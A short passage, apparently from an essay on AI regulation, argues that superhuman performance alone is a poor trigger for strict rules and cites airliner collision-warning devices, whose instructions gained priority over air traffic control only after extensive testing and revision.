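This objection is right that superhuman performance alone is a bad trigger for strict rules. A bad move in chess only loses a game, and a person who asks a program for advice can ignore it. Narrow systems that make decisions on which lives depend usually have a long history of checks as well as a good record. For example, airliners carry a device that warns pilots of a possible collision and instructs them to climb or descend. Pilots must normally follow these instructions even if they conflict with those from air traffic control. Regulators gave the device's instructions priority only after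 extensive testing, and changed its software and the rules for using it when accidents and near misses exposed faults.
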